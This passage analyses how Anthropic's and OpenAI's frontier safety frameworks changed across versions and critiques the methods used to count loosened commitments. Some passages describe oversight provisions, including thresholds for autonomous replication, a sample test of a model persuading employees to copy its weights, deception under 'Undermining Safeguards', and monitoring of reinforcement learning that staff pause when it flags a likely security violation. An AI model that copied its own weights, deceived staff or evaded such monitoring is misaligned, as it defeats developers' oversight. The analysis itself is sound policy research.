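The four revisions since the rewrite did not change the structure, so most provisions are easy to find. Version 3.2 clearly strengthened one by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve outside reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust. The Trust can also request a review and must receive regular briefings.

In version 3.3, Anthropic lowered the level of harm required to meet the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but probably raised the level of model capability required. Version 3.0 covered significant help with weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new threshold may therefore be easier or harder to reach, depending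 on the model.

Version 3.4 similarly added one disclosure requirement and weakened another. Anthropic must now acknowledge each redaction in a public Risk Report. It had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. By this version, the sabotage threshold had also been renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", with the same definition.

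The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document that Anthropic introduced with version 3.0, contains goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments". A goal can disappear from the Roadmap because Anthropic has achieved it. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced the goal of launching ambitious security research projects with more detailed goals for the projects it had launched, and announced that it had completed an internal report on data retention. Calling either goal "deleted" would be misleading, so a correspondence table for the Roadmap needs another status, "completed", with a reference to Anthropic's evidence.

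Readers need the old goals to use that status. Anthropic promises to keep past Roadmaps on the same page as the current one, and to discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports. It will also "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve the goal. Zhu's collection has the Roadmaps of February and July 2026 but lists none for the April update, and his February copy comes from the Internet Archive. Saving each Roadmap as it appears would help anyone tracing a goal, because comparing only February with July could miss a goal that Anthropic added in April and dropped before July.

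## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: where the old categories and levels went

OpenAI has reorganized its framework only once, between the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It explained more of the rearrangement than Anthropic did. Version 2 includes a twelve-item changelog and a box showing where most of the displaced risk categories went. Most of the categories are therefore easy to match, but it is harder to find out what OpenAI still has to do about each one.

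In the Beta, OpenAI rated a model's risk in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical, once before safeguards and once after, and recorded both ratings in a table called the Scorecard. The status column in the table below again gives the result of the situation test.

| Beta | Version 2 | Type of link | Status | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Categories** | | | | |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity (Tracked) | Kept | Preserved; Critical is easier to reach | OpenAI rewrote the High threshold |
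| CBRN: biological and chemical | Biological and Chemical (Tracked) | Split | Weakened | – |
| CBRN: nuclear and radiological | Nuclear and Radiological (Research) | Split | Limits deleted | OpenAI still tests refusals |
| Model autonomy: AI research | AI Self-improvement (Tracked) | Split | Weakened | The thresholds use different measures |
| Model autonomy: self-replication | Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (Research) | Split | Limits deleted | OpenAI may track it later |
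| Model autonomy: chains of actions | Long-range Autonomy (Research) | Split | No limits to lose | – |
| Persuasion | None for the category as a whole | No counterpart | Limits deleted | Tests for deception partly survive |
| **Rules** | | | | |
| Release only if safeguards bring the risk to Medium or below | Release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | One-to-one | Weakened, with some gains | The rules share no scale |
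| Develop further only if safeguards bring the risk to High or below | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | One-to-one | Probably preserved | What counts as specifying them? |
| Test versions fine-tuned for misuse | Test a version that rarely refuses | One-to-one | Weakened | – |
| Test whenever effective compute more than doubles | Test at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts justify it | One-to-one | Weakened | – |
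| Independent audits of the Scorecard | Third-party testing if OpenAI deems it warranted | Merged | Weakened | – |
| Access for outside researchers and governments | The same clauses | Merged | Weakened | Could count as deleted |
| Monthly risk report to leadership and the board | Capabilities Report before each covered release | One-to-one | Weakened | The reports differ in purpose |
| Yearly safety drills | None | No counterpart | Deleted | – |

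### What Tracked and Research status require

In version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or beyond remedy. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability that doesn't meet all these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm may become a Research Category.

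| | Tracked Category | Research Category |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Testing | Every covered model before release | No fixed tests; OpenAI works on developing them |
| Safeguards | Before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Listed as a "potential response" |
| Publication | Results for major releases | Summaries "where feasible" |
| Internal review | The Safety Advisory Group reviews each covered release | The group receives periodic reviews of the research |

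A category can therefore cover the same subject as before but no longer limit what OpenAI can develop or release. Suppose a model can earn money, copy itself to new servers and keep running with very little human instruction. In the Beta, this was enough for a Critical rating in model autonomy. OpenAI could not develop the model further until safeguards had brought the risk down to High, or release it until they had brought it down to Medium. In version 2, the potential response is to "Convert Autonomous Replication and Adaptation to a Tracked Category". OpenAI would then have to set thresholds for the new category before any limit could apply.

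Nuclear and radiological weapons lost their limits in the same way. OpenAI says it made the change because fissile material is hard to obtain and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It adds that it still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and tests whether they do. But a model that could help someone with basic training build a radiological weapon, which the Beta would have rated High, has no level in version 2.

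Making Long-range Autonomy a Research Category may have strengthened the rules on long chains of actions. In the Beta, a model that could reliably complete such chains was only at Medium, which carried no limits. In version 2, the potential response for Long-range Autonomy is a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

### Changed thresholds in the Tracked Categories

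OpenAI also changed the thresholds for the categories it still tracks. The cases below compare the old and new thresholds, assuming that the model in each row meets no other condition for a higher level.

| What the model can do | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
| Help an expert develop a weak new biological threat | High | Below High |
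| Help anyone, even without training, make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Find a way to double the efficiency of AI training, entirely on its own | Critical | High at most |

The cybersecurity change made the framework stricter, and it later mattered. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical because it could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. The corresponding condition in the Beta required a model to do this "across all software projects", which is a far higher bar. (Another condition, on planning and carrying out new kinds of attack, is the same in both versions.)

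The other three changes made the framework looser. OpenAI had included weak new biological threats in the Beta because it regarded the ability to create them as an early sign that worse threats would follow, and version 2 doesn't explain why they no longer count.

AI self-improvement also has lighter safeguards than the other Tracked Categories. At High, the table of safeguards in version 2 lists only security controls for this category, which protect the model from theft. But a general rule elsewhere requires safeguards before OpenAI releases any High model, so it is unclear whether a model that is High only in self-improvement needs more than security controls. In the Beta, OpenAI could not release such a model until safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium.

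### Persuasion

Persuasion is the best test of whether a category has moved or disappeared, because OpenAI states that it now handles the subject elsewhere. The first of the Beta's two worked examples was also about persuasion. In it, a newly trained model reaches High, so OpenAI holds back its release until safeguards have reduced the risk to Medium. OpenAI also tightens security against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. An outside audit then confirms the result, if OpenAI can find qualified auditors.

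In the post announcing version 2, OpenAI assigns persuasion to three other places: the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI explains in version 2 that persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also mentions its work on a standard for labelling the origin of content and its support for state laws on the subject.

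The table compares the limits in the Beta with those in the other rules, as OpenAI describes them in version 2.

| Level in the Beta | How persuasive the model is | Limits in the Beta | Limits in the other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | None | Restrictions on political use |
| Medium | Like a typical op-ed or a conversation with an ordinary person | None | The same restrictions |
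| High | Like "a country-wide change agent" | No release until the risk is down to Medium; tighter security | The same restrictions, but no limit on release |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests | As for High, and no further development until the risk is down to High | The same restrictions, but no limit on release or development |

The other rules require more at the lower two levels, where the Beta set no limits. They also apply to models already in use. OpenAI describes nothing that would stop it from releasing a model at the upper two levels.

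A critic can therefore reply that OpenAI has replaced a limit on itself with limits on its users, who may ignore them. Investigations of misuse begin only after release, and restrictions on campaigning don't stop anyone from stealing the model. The critic can also quote the Beta, which called Critical persuasion "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The Beta's definition of catastrophic risk already covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI does not say which of the five criteria persuasion now fails, although its wording suggests severity.

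OpenAI's strongest argument is that laboratory tests may reveal little about persuasion, because the harm depends on who sends the messages, to whom and how often. Watching how people use a model could reveal more. This is a reasonable argument for changing the policy, but a promise to investigate misuse is not a counterpart of a promise to withhold a model, and the limits on release and development have been removed.

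OpenAI dropped these limits in version 2 and pointed to rules and work that already existed, so "relocated" would be a misleading label. Version 2 links to editions of the Model Spec from May 2024 and February 2025 and to a misuse report from February 2025, all of which are older than version 2.

Part of the old persuasion category stayed in the framework. In the Beta, OpenAI included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. One sample test was whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights to a new location. In version 2, deception belongs to a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering appears under Long-range Autonomy. This connection appears in neither the box on moved categories nor the changelog, and a reader who searched version 2 for "persuasion" would miss it.

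### From four levels to two

OpenAI explains in the changelog that it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This may be true in practice, since OpenAI reports that none of its models had yet been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. But Medium was essential to the Beta's text, because it was the highest risk level at which OpenAI could release a model.

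| Rating before safeguards | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Release allowed | Release allowed |
| High | Release only if safeguards bring the risk to Medium or below | Release only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Critical, in development | Continue only if safeguards bring the risk to High or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, then apply them |
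| Critical, ready for release | Release only if safeguards bring the risk to Medium or below | Release only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |

Losing the labels makes no difference to models below High. For models at High or above, OpenAI replaced a fixed ceiling with a judgment. Under the Beta, it would run the same tests on a model before and after adding safeguards. A model that scored High on biology questions could fall to Medium after safety training taught it to refuse most of them, even if determined users could still get round the refusals. The Beta called for testing the "worst known case", but OpenAI now considers the before-and-after approach "flawed". Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group examines how well each safeguard works, including monitoring and access restrictions.

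This can make version 2 stricter, because a low score on the repeated tests is no longer enough, or looser, because OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means and may consider the risk from other companies' models. Version 2 also adds an exception that the Beta did not have, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

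Astra was the first model to test the rules for Critical capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating and was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Other work on the model continued. Whether this partial pause complied with the rule to "halt further development" depends on whether the controls OpenAI announced that month count as specified safeguards. OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It did not do so, but it had not promised to.

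On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release. As part of the evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also described monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced features. The Beta would have required OpenAI to show that Astra, with its safeguards, rated no higher than Medium, a level whose definition gives the example of halving the time attackers need for key tasks. The post doesn't give that rating, so readers can't tell from it whether the old rule would have allowed the release.

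### Outside access and audits

In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The nearest passage in version 2 applies only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing. OpenAI will then work with third parties to evaluate the model independently, "when available and feasible". A similar clause covers outside tests of safeguards.

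The old promise could be labeled "deleted" because it applied to model releases in general, while the new clause lets OpenAI decide whether outsiders test a model at all and doesn't mention governments. It could also be labeled "weakened" because both passages have the same purpose, which the Beta describes as increasing "the depth of red-teaming and testing".

"Weakened" seems the better result, because OpenAI still has to involve outside testers if it concludes that a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. It also can't easily avoid considering whether a model needs that testing, because the Safety Advisory Group must review a report on each covered model and decide what to do next. The entry should still record that OpenAI now has no duty to give outsiders access to a model it considers low-risk.

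In the Beta, OpenAI separately promised that independent third parties would audit the Scorecard's evaluations and the corresponding safeguards as often as the Safety Advisory Group specified. The closest counterpart is again the clauses on third-party testing, so OpenAI has in effect merged audits with access. Version 2 does require regular independent audits of security controls. These check whether someone could steal a model, not whether OpenAI has rated its abilities correctly, though they are easy to mistake for the old audits.

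OpenAI has since given outsiders more access than version 2 requires. In August 2026 it promised to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test Astra. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. These arrangements do not restore the old promise, because OpenAI could end them without changing its framework.

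### Tests on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected material. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for the kind of misuse in question. Such tests show what an attacker might achieve by training a model on, say, laboratory protocols.

In version 2, OpenAI instead tests a variant of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add "if the weights will be released". The promise is therefore weaker for models whose weights OpenAI doesn't release, because testing a model that never refuses shows its existing capabilities but not those that further training could add. OpenAI could argue that ordinary users can't retrain a model without its weights. But someone who stole the weights could, and customers could to some extent if OpenAI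 offers fine-tuning as a service. Version 2 partly covers fine-tuning by customers, because enabling it can count as a new deployment that needs its own assessment.

Searching for "fine-tune" can lead to the wrong match. Under a footnote in version 2, most models that OpenAI fine-tunes from a model already assessed as below High don't need extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. The Beta's promise was about how to test a model, so the two passages are not counterparts.

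### The twelve-item changelog

OpenAI introduces its changelog with "Key changes include", so it does not claim the list is complete. The table compares each item with the text of both versions.

| Item | OpenAI's description | What changed in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clarifies how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate | Ratings now measure capability, without a second rating after safeguards |
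| 2 | Defines High and Critical; removes Low and Medium | Also removes the ceiling for release |
| 3 | Gives criteria for tracking a capability | New |
| 4 | Updates the Tracked Categories | As described for persuasion and nuclear risks; doesn't mention the old autonomy category |
| 5 | Introduces Research Categories | Self-replication loses its limits |
| 6 | Gives more detail on testing methods | Narrows the promise to test fine-tuned versions |
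| 7 | Provides safeguards for specific risks | New detail |
| 8 | Establishes Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports | The first replaces the Scorecard |
| 9 | Clarifies how to judge safeguards | Replaces the repeated tests |
| 10 | "Deprioritize safety drills" | No duty to hold drills remains |
| 11 | Clarifies the focus on marginal risk | Adds an exception for other developers' releases |
| 12 | Clarifies governance | Drops the monthly report and the Preparedness team's duties |

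The changelog is most useful for the categories. Item 4 shows that persuasion has been removed from the framework and that nuclear and radiological risks have become a Research Category, but it omits that both have lost their limits. Only the box in the main text explains what happened to model autonomy.

Four of the twelve items begin with "Clarify", but items 9 and 11 describe a new method and a new exception. In item 8 of the changelog, OpenAI "establish[es]" Capabilities Reports, but in the announcement post it describes them as "formerly known as" the Preparedness Scorecard. Someone who read only the changelog could record an addition and a deletion, even though OpenAI had renamed and reworked an existing document.

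The changelog omits the external-access promise, the audits, the compute trigger and all the specific threshold changes in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. One of those changes made the Critical threshold for cybersecurity stricter, so OpenAI left out at least one change that reflected well on it.

Item 12 also doesn't indicate that the Beta's "dedicated team" for preparedness research is gone from the text. In the Beta, this team ran the evaluations, updated the Scorecard and wrote the monthly reports. Version 2 gives it no duties by name. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. Disbanding it would have broken a commitment in the Beta but would not by itself break one in version 2.

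### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published in May 2026, seems at first to bring back the Beta's four categories. It serves as the company's framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice.

| Beta | Version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cyber offense, with three tiers |
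| CBRN | Biological and Chemical; Nuclear and Radiological | CBRN, with three tiers |
| Persuasion | None for the category as a whole | Harmful manipulation, with no tiers |
| Model autonomy | AI Self-improvement; Long-range Autonomy; Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Loss of control, with three tiers |

The framework uses the name "CBRN" again but does not restore the nuclear and radiological limits. OpenAI promises only further research and consultation on those risks. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow version 2's High and Critical thresholds. Tier 1 roughly combines what the Beta called Low and Medium. The loss of control category reunites most of the old autonomy category and adds deception. OpenAI calls the loss of control tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement.

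Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so it is a plausible successor to persuasion. OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may be better than testing before it. The document forbids releasing any model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but without tiers it doesn't indicate how much manipulation would be unacceptable. The public document is only a summary, so the EU's AI Office may have a more detailed text.

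OpenAI brought back the subject of the Beta's persuasion category in the Frontier Governance Framework, but without the old limits on release and development. For the thirteen months before that, it had no such category in either framework. Someone who compared the Beta directly with the Frontier Governance Framework might miss this gap and conclude that the category had survived under a new name. A fair entry would be "Limits deleted in April 2025; subject restored without tiers in a companion document in May 2026."

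In the new document, OpenAI promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update. This is stronger than the rule in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI promises a review at least once a year but not a changelog. OpenAI could therefore publish version 3 without one.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. It gave no date or draft for the revision, so it is too early to know whether the old categories and thresholds will stay where they are.

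Version 3 does not seem to be out yet. The clearest sign of progress is OpenAI's 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI adds that it is "working on a framework to codify these practices", which could become version 3 or another companion document.

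Anyone comparing version 3 with version 2 will also need OpenAI's August posts, which announced rules that are in neither version. One rule requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

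If version 3 required this monitoring only for models with Critical capability, the requirement would look like a new safeguard compared with version 2. But it would be weaker than the August post, because models at Sol's level would no longer need the monitoring.

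## How matching choices change the measured result

Many of the individual matches in the Anthropic and OpenAI comparisons come from Zhu, who also totals his results across seven developers. By his count, 75% of the changes developers made to existing commitments loosened them. Some disputed matching choices hardly affect that figure, but others can change it, or the figures reported alongside it, even when the policies stay the same.

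### What Zhu counted

Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions by the seven developers that had published at least two labelled versions. His data set has 710 rows. Most rows record a commitment from the earlier version and what happened to it, and the rest record commitments that first appear in the later version. A commitment that lasts through several revisions has a separate row for each revision.

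Zhu's rule counts two provisions as counterparts only if they share a category and an object, regardless of their number, section or wording. Six of his nine categories concern evidence about risk: what the developer evaluates, when, by what method, with which outsiders, what it publishes, and what it must do in response to a result. The other three are governance, security and mitigation. The rule does not define "object", which leaves room for judgment. For example, a trigger based on computing power and a schedule of reports share an object if the trigger's object is taken to be regular assessment, but not if it is taken to be growth in computing power.

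Each row gets one of six outcomes. An old commitment can be retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated, and a new one counts as added. The table groups weakened, removed and relocated commitments as "loosened".

| Developer (revisions) | Old commitments | Retained | Strengthened | Loosened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2) | 142 | 25 | 14 | 103 | 48 |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 72 | 33 | 16 | 23 | 19 |
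| Meta (1) | 49 | 25 | 13 | 11 | 57 |
| Microsoft (1) | 40 | 27 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Naver (1) | 17 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| OpenAI (1) | 41 | 9 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| xAI (4) | 175 | 109 | 23 | 43 | 22 |
| **Total** | **536** | **230** | **76** | **230** | **173** |

(Zhu's figures for individual revisions include one more strengthened DeepMind commitment, which his overall total leaves out.)

Of the 306 commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) were loosened. Whether relocating a commitment loosens it is debatable, but only eight of the 230 depend on the answer. Without them, the share is 222 of 298, still about 75%. These eight matter more to anyone who relies on the developers' own accounts, because those accounts failed to identify six of them. Leaving out the 54 changes that Zhu flagged as mixed lowers the share to 70%, and leaving out Anthropic lowers it to 67%.

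The choice of denominator has a much larger effect. About three quarters of the 306 changes loosen the policies, but those changes exclude the 173 additions. The loosened share is 48% if additions are included, and 43% as a share of all 536 old commitments. The same rows could therefore support a headline that most changes loosen the policies or one that fewer than half do. The effect is largest for Meta, which added so much that its loosened share falls from 46% to 14% when additions are included.

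The number of additions counted depends on how much of the old text is still available. Naver's 2024 framework is public only as an English summary page, so details in the full text of the next version can look new even if they aren't. Zhu says he probably counted too many additions for Naver.

### Commitments, sections and themes

The unit of counting also changes the result. By Zhu's strict standard, the developers' accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes (252 of 392). Counting sections instead of commitments lowered the share to 49% (of 170 sections).

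Part of that fall comes from how Zhu classified sections with several changes. Suppose a section contains four changed commitments and the changelog identifies one. Three quarters of the changes are unannounced when he counts by commitment, but when he counts by section, he treats the whole section as announced. He also tried a majority rule, under which a section is unannounced if more than half of its changes are, and got 58%. So the larger unit accounts for about six points of the fall, and the generous treatment of partly announced sections accounts for the other nine.

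Other analysts use even larger units. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 under six headings, while Zhu counts 86 material changes in it. For Google DeepMind's revision from 2.0 to 3.0, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists five changes and Zhu counts 32. One of the five combines less precise thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research into a single change.

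These counts can't confirm or contradict one another. The list of five was also drawn up for a different purpose, to explain why DeepMind's scores had fallen on particular criteria, so it contains only changes for the worse. Zhu found seven strengthened commitments and eight additions in the same revision. Someone who took the five as a sample of DeepMind's changes would conclude that every change weakened the policy.

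### Missed matches and false matches

Medical researchers make the same two kinds of error when they link records. They can miss a link and count one patient as two, or make a false link and count two patients as one. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, give the example of two hospital admissions, which appear as one person admitted twice if the researcher links the records, or as two people admitted once each if not.

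In a policy comparison, matching too narrowly counts provisions as deleted when they were only moved, merged or renamed, while matching too broadly hides real deletions.

Accepting weaker matches can add far more false links than true ones. *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases* linked Brazilian records of stillbirths with notifications of dengue during pregnancy, and compared the results with 191 links known to be correct. With a strict threshold, one program made 125 links, of which 102 were correct. With a relaxed threshold, it made 788 links, of which 114 were correct, so the change added 12 true links and 651 false ones.

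A person comparing two policies of about sixty commitments each won't make hundreds of false matches, but the errors may distort the result more. Doidge and Harron warn that linkage errors have the most potential for bias when they are associated with what the study measures, and here they probably are. When a developer rewrites a commitment more thoroughly, its counterpart is harder to find and its substance is more likely to have changed.

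### An illustration with Anthropic's version 3.0

Zhu counts 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0: 56 loosened commitments, 4 strengthened ones and 26 additions. The alternatives below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a stricter reader decides that ten of the weakened commitments have no real counterpart and records each as a deletion plus an addition. The deletions still count as loosened, so the number of loosened commitments stays at 56. The ten additions raise the total to 96, so the loosened share falls from 65% to 58% and the revision looks milder, even though the reader recorded ten more deletions.

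Suppose a reader applies a broader matching rule and counts ten of the 26 additions as second counterparts of commitments already recorded as weakened. Removing those ten rows lowers the total to 76 and raises the loosened share to 74%.

| Loosened commitments as a share of | Zhu's matches | Ten matches rejected | Ten additions absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All material changes, with additions | 56 of 86 (65%) | 56 of 96 (58%) | 56 of 76 (74%) |
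| Old commitments that changed | 56 of 60 (93%) | 56 of 60 (93%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| All old commitments | 56 of 69 (81%) | 56 of 69 (81%) | 56 of 69 (81%) |

The lower two rows stay the same because neither includes additions. Doidge and Harron explain that splitting and merging become possible when researchers can't identify their units until they have linked the records. A reader can list the old commitments before matching, but can list the changes only afterward. Because Zhu's 75% leaves out additions, this kind of disagreement doesn't affect it.

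If a reader overlooks the counterpart of a commitment that the developer strengthened, the reader records a deletion and the loosened share goes up. Overlooking the counterpart of an unchanged commitment also raises the loosened share, and it makes the developer look secretive because no changelog will mention the false deletion. If Zhu had overlooked 20 such counterparts in the eight revisions that came with an account, he would have recorded 20 false deletions and 20 false additions, all unannounced, and the strict share would have been 68% instead of 64%.

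A broader rule can also change a judgment from "weakened" to "retained", because two counterparts may together require everything that the old commitment did. If that happened to five of the ten commitments in the last column, the share of all old commitments that Anthropic loosened would fall from 81% to 74%.

### How stable the matches are

Zhu's corrections show how often a match can be judged either way. His first review of the model's coding changed only four outcomes. He then re-examined the 249 rows where at least one of the three repeat runs disagreed with him. Those runs had no access to the earlier codes. Fresh copies of the model also coded those rows blind, and he reviewed the remaining disagreements. These steps changed 43 outcomes.

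Zhu prints the old and new results for some of the disputed rows, including these:

| Old commitment | First result | Final result | Counterpart he accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: assess after fourfold compute growth or six months | Removed | Weakened | Risk Report schedule |
| Anthropic: plans for security audits | Removed | Relocated | Statement in the compliance framework |
| OpenAI: access for outside researchers and governments | Removed | Weakened | Third-party testing at OpenAI's discretion |
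| Naver: evaluate every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | Removed | Weakened | Assessments before and after launch |

He had accepted both Anthropic results without reviewing them individually, after a spot check of 45 such rows led to only one change.

All four commitments count as loosened before and after the correction, which helps explain why the overall share of changes that loosened a commitment moved only from 77% to 75%. But moving these four rows cut the number of removals by more than a tenth, to 31 in the eight revisions with an account. It is therefore much safer to claim that three quarters of the changes loosened a commitment than to say how many commitments developers deleted.

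The repeat runs agreed closely on outcomes (0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the codebook is clear enough for the model to reach the same answer repeatedly, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. Every run started from the same list of commitments, so this agreement doesn't test how Zhu divided the documents, and no second human coded any of the rows.

Coders can also agree closely and still get noticeably different totals. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows, and their agreement with Zhu's outcomes was 0.92. They put the loosened share in that sample at 78% and 77%, while his codes gave 85%. The sample is small, so a few rows account for the gap. But Zhu's 95% interval for the overall share, 70% to 80%, leaves out such differences because it treats the coding as fixed.

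Researchers disagree about how much it matters that the coders were models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 models and three doctoral students the same instructions for 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerned taxes. On the tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an agreement with them between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that divided the students. This supports treating Zhu's disputed rows as ambiguous cases and not simply as mistakes by the model, though answering a yes-or-no question about one text is easier than finding a provision's counterpart in a long policy.

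However, models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models. All of Zhu's coders were Claude models. If every run had made the same mistake and Zhu had accepted it, the row would not have been on his list of disputed cases.

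Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how labeling mistakes affect a study's conclusions. They used 18 models to label texts for 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even with the most capable models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance and lower for large effects.

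By that standard, Zhu's finding that most changes loosened a commitment is fairly safe, because 75% is far from half. His finding that developers announce loosened commitments less often than strengthened ones is less safe. Under the strict standard, 70% of the loosened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones were unannounced (p = 0.022). If a mention of the subject counts as an announcement, the figures are 33% and 30%, and the difference could easily be chance.

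### What a study should report

*GUILD*, a guide for health researchers on studies of linked data sets, asks the people who supply, link and analyse the data to share the choices that affect linkage errors. A study of safety policies should likewise publish its list of commitments and its matching rule, with examples of accepted and rejected pairs. Clear rules make a difference. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

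The proportion of provisions matched is hard to interpret. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* points out that a match rate is useful only if one knows how many records should match. Nobody knows that number for policies, because some provisions really were removed.

The study should also mark each uncertain match and give the results both ways. Nakamura and colleagues propose a similar method for ambiguous texts. If *N* is the number of old commitments, *D* the number that clearly have no counterpart and *U* the number that may or may not have one, then:

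> *D* ÷ *N* ≤ share deleted ≤ (*D* + *U*) ÷ *N*

In the five-clause example, no clause was clearly deleted and one may have been, so the share deleted is between zero and 20%. Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a case as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative remains. Marking too many cases as ambiguous only widens the range, while marking too few can make it too narrow.

For the other results, repeating the whole comparison under a broad and a narrow matching rule is better, because one new passage may be a candidate for several old ones. The broad rule might accept any passage that serves the same purpose, and the narrow rule only a passage that requires the same kind of action in some of the same situations. Anthropic's compute trigger would count as weakened under the broad rule and removed under the narrow one. If a conclusion changes with the rule, it should be reported with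 both figures.

A study should test its matching against known answers. Doidge and Harron describe doing this with records that should not link, such as linking people known to be alive to a register of deaths. A policy researcher could add a few invented commitments to the old ones and check whether the coder matches them to anything in the new version.

A second person should match both the rows on which the models disagree and a random sample of the commitments, since only the random sample can reveal mistakes that all the models share. The sample can be small. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the models' errors. Zhu has published the instructions and texts for his fifty-row sample, so another researcher could start with those.
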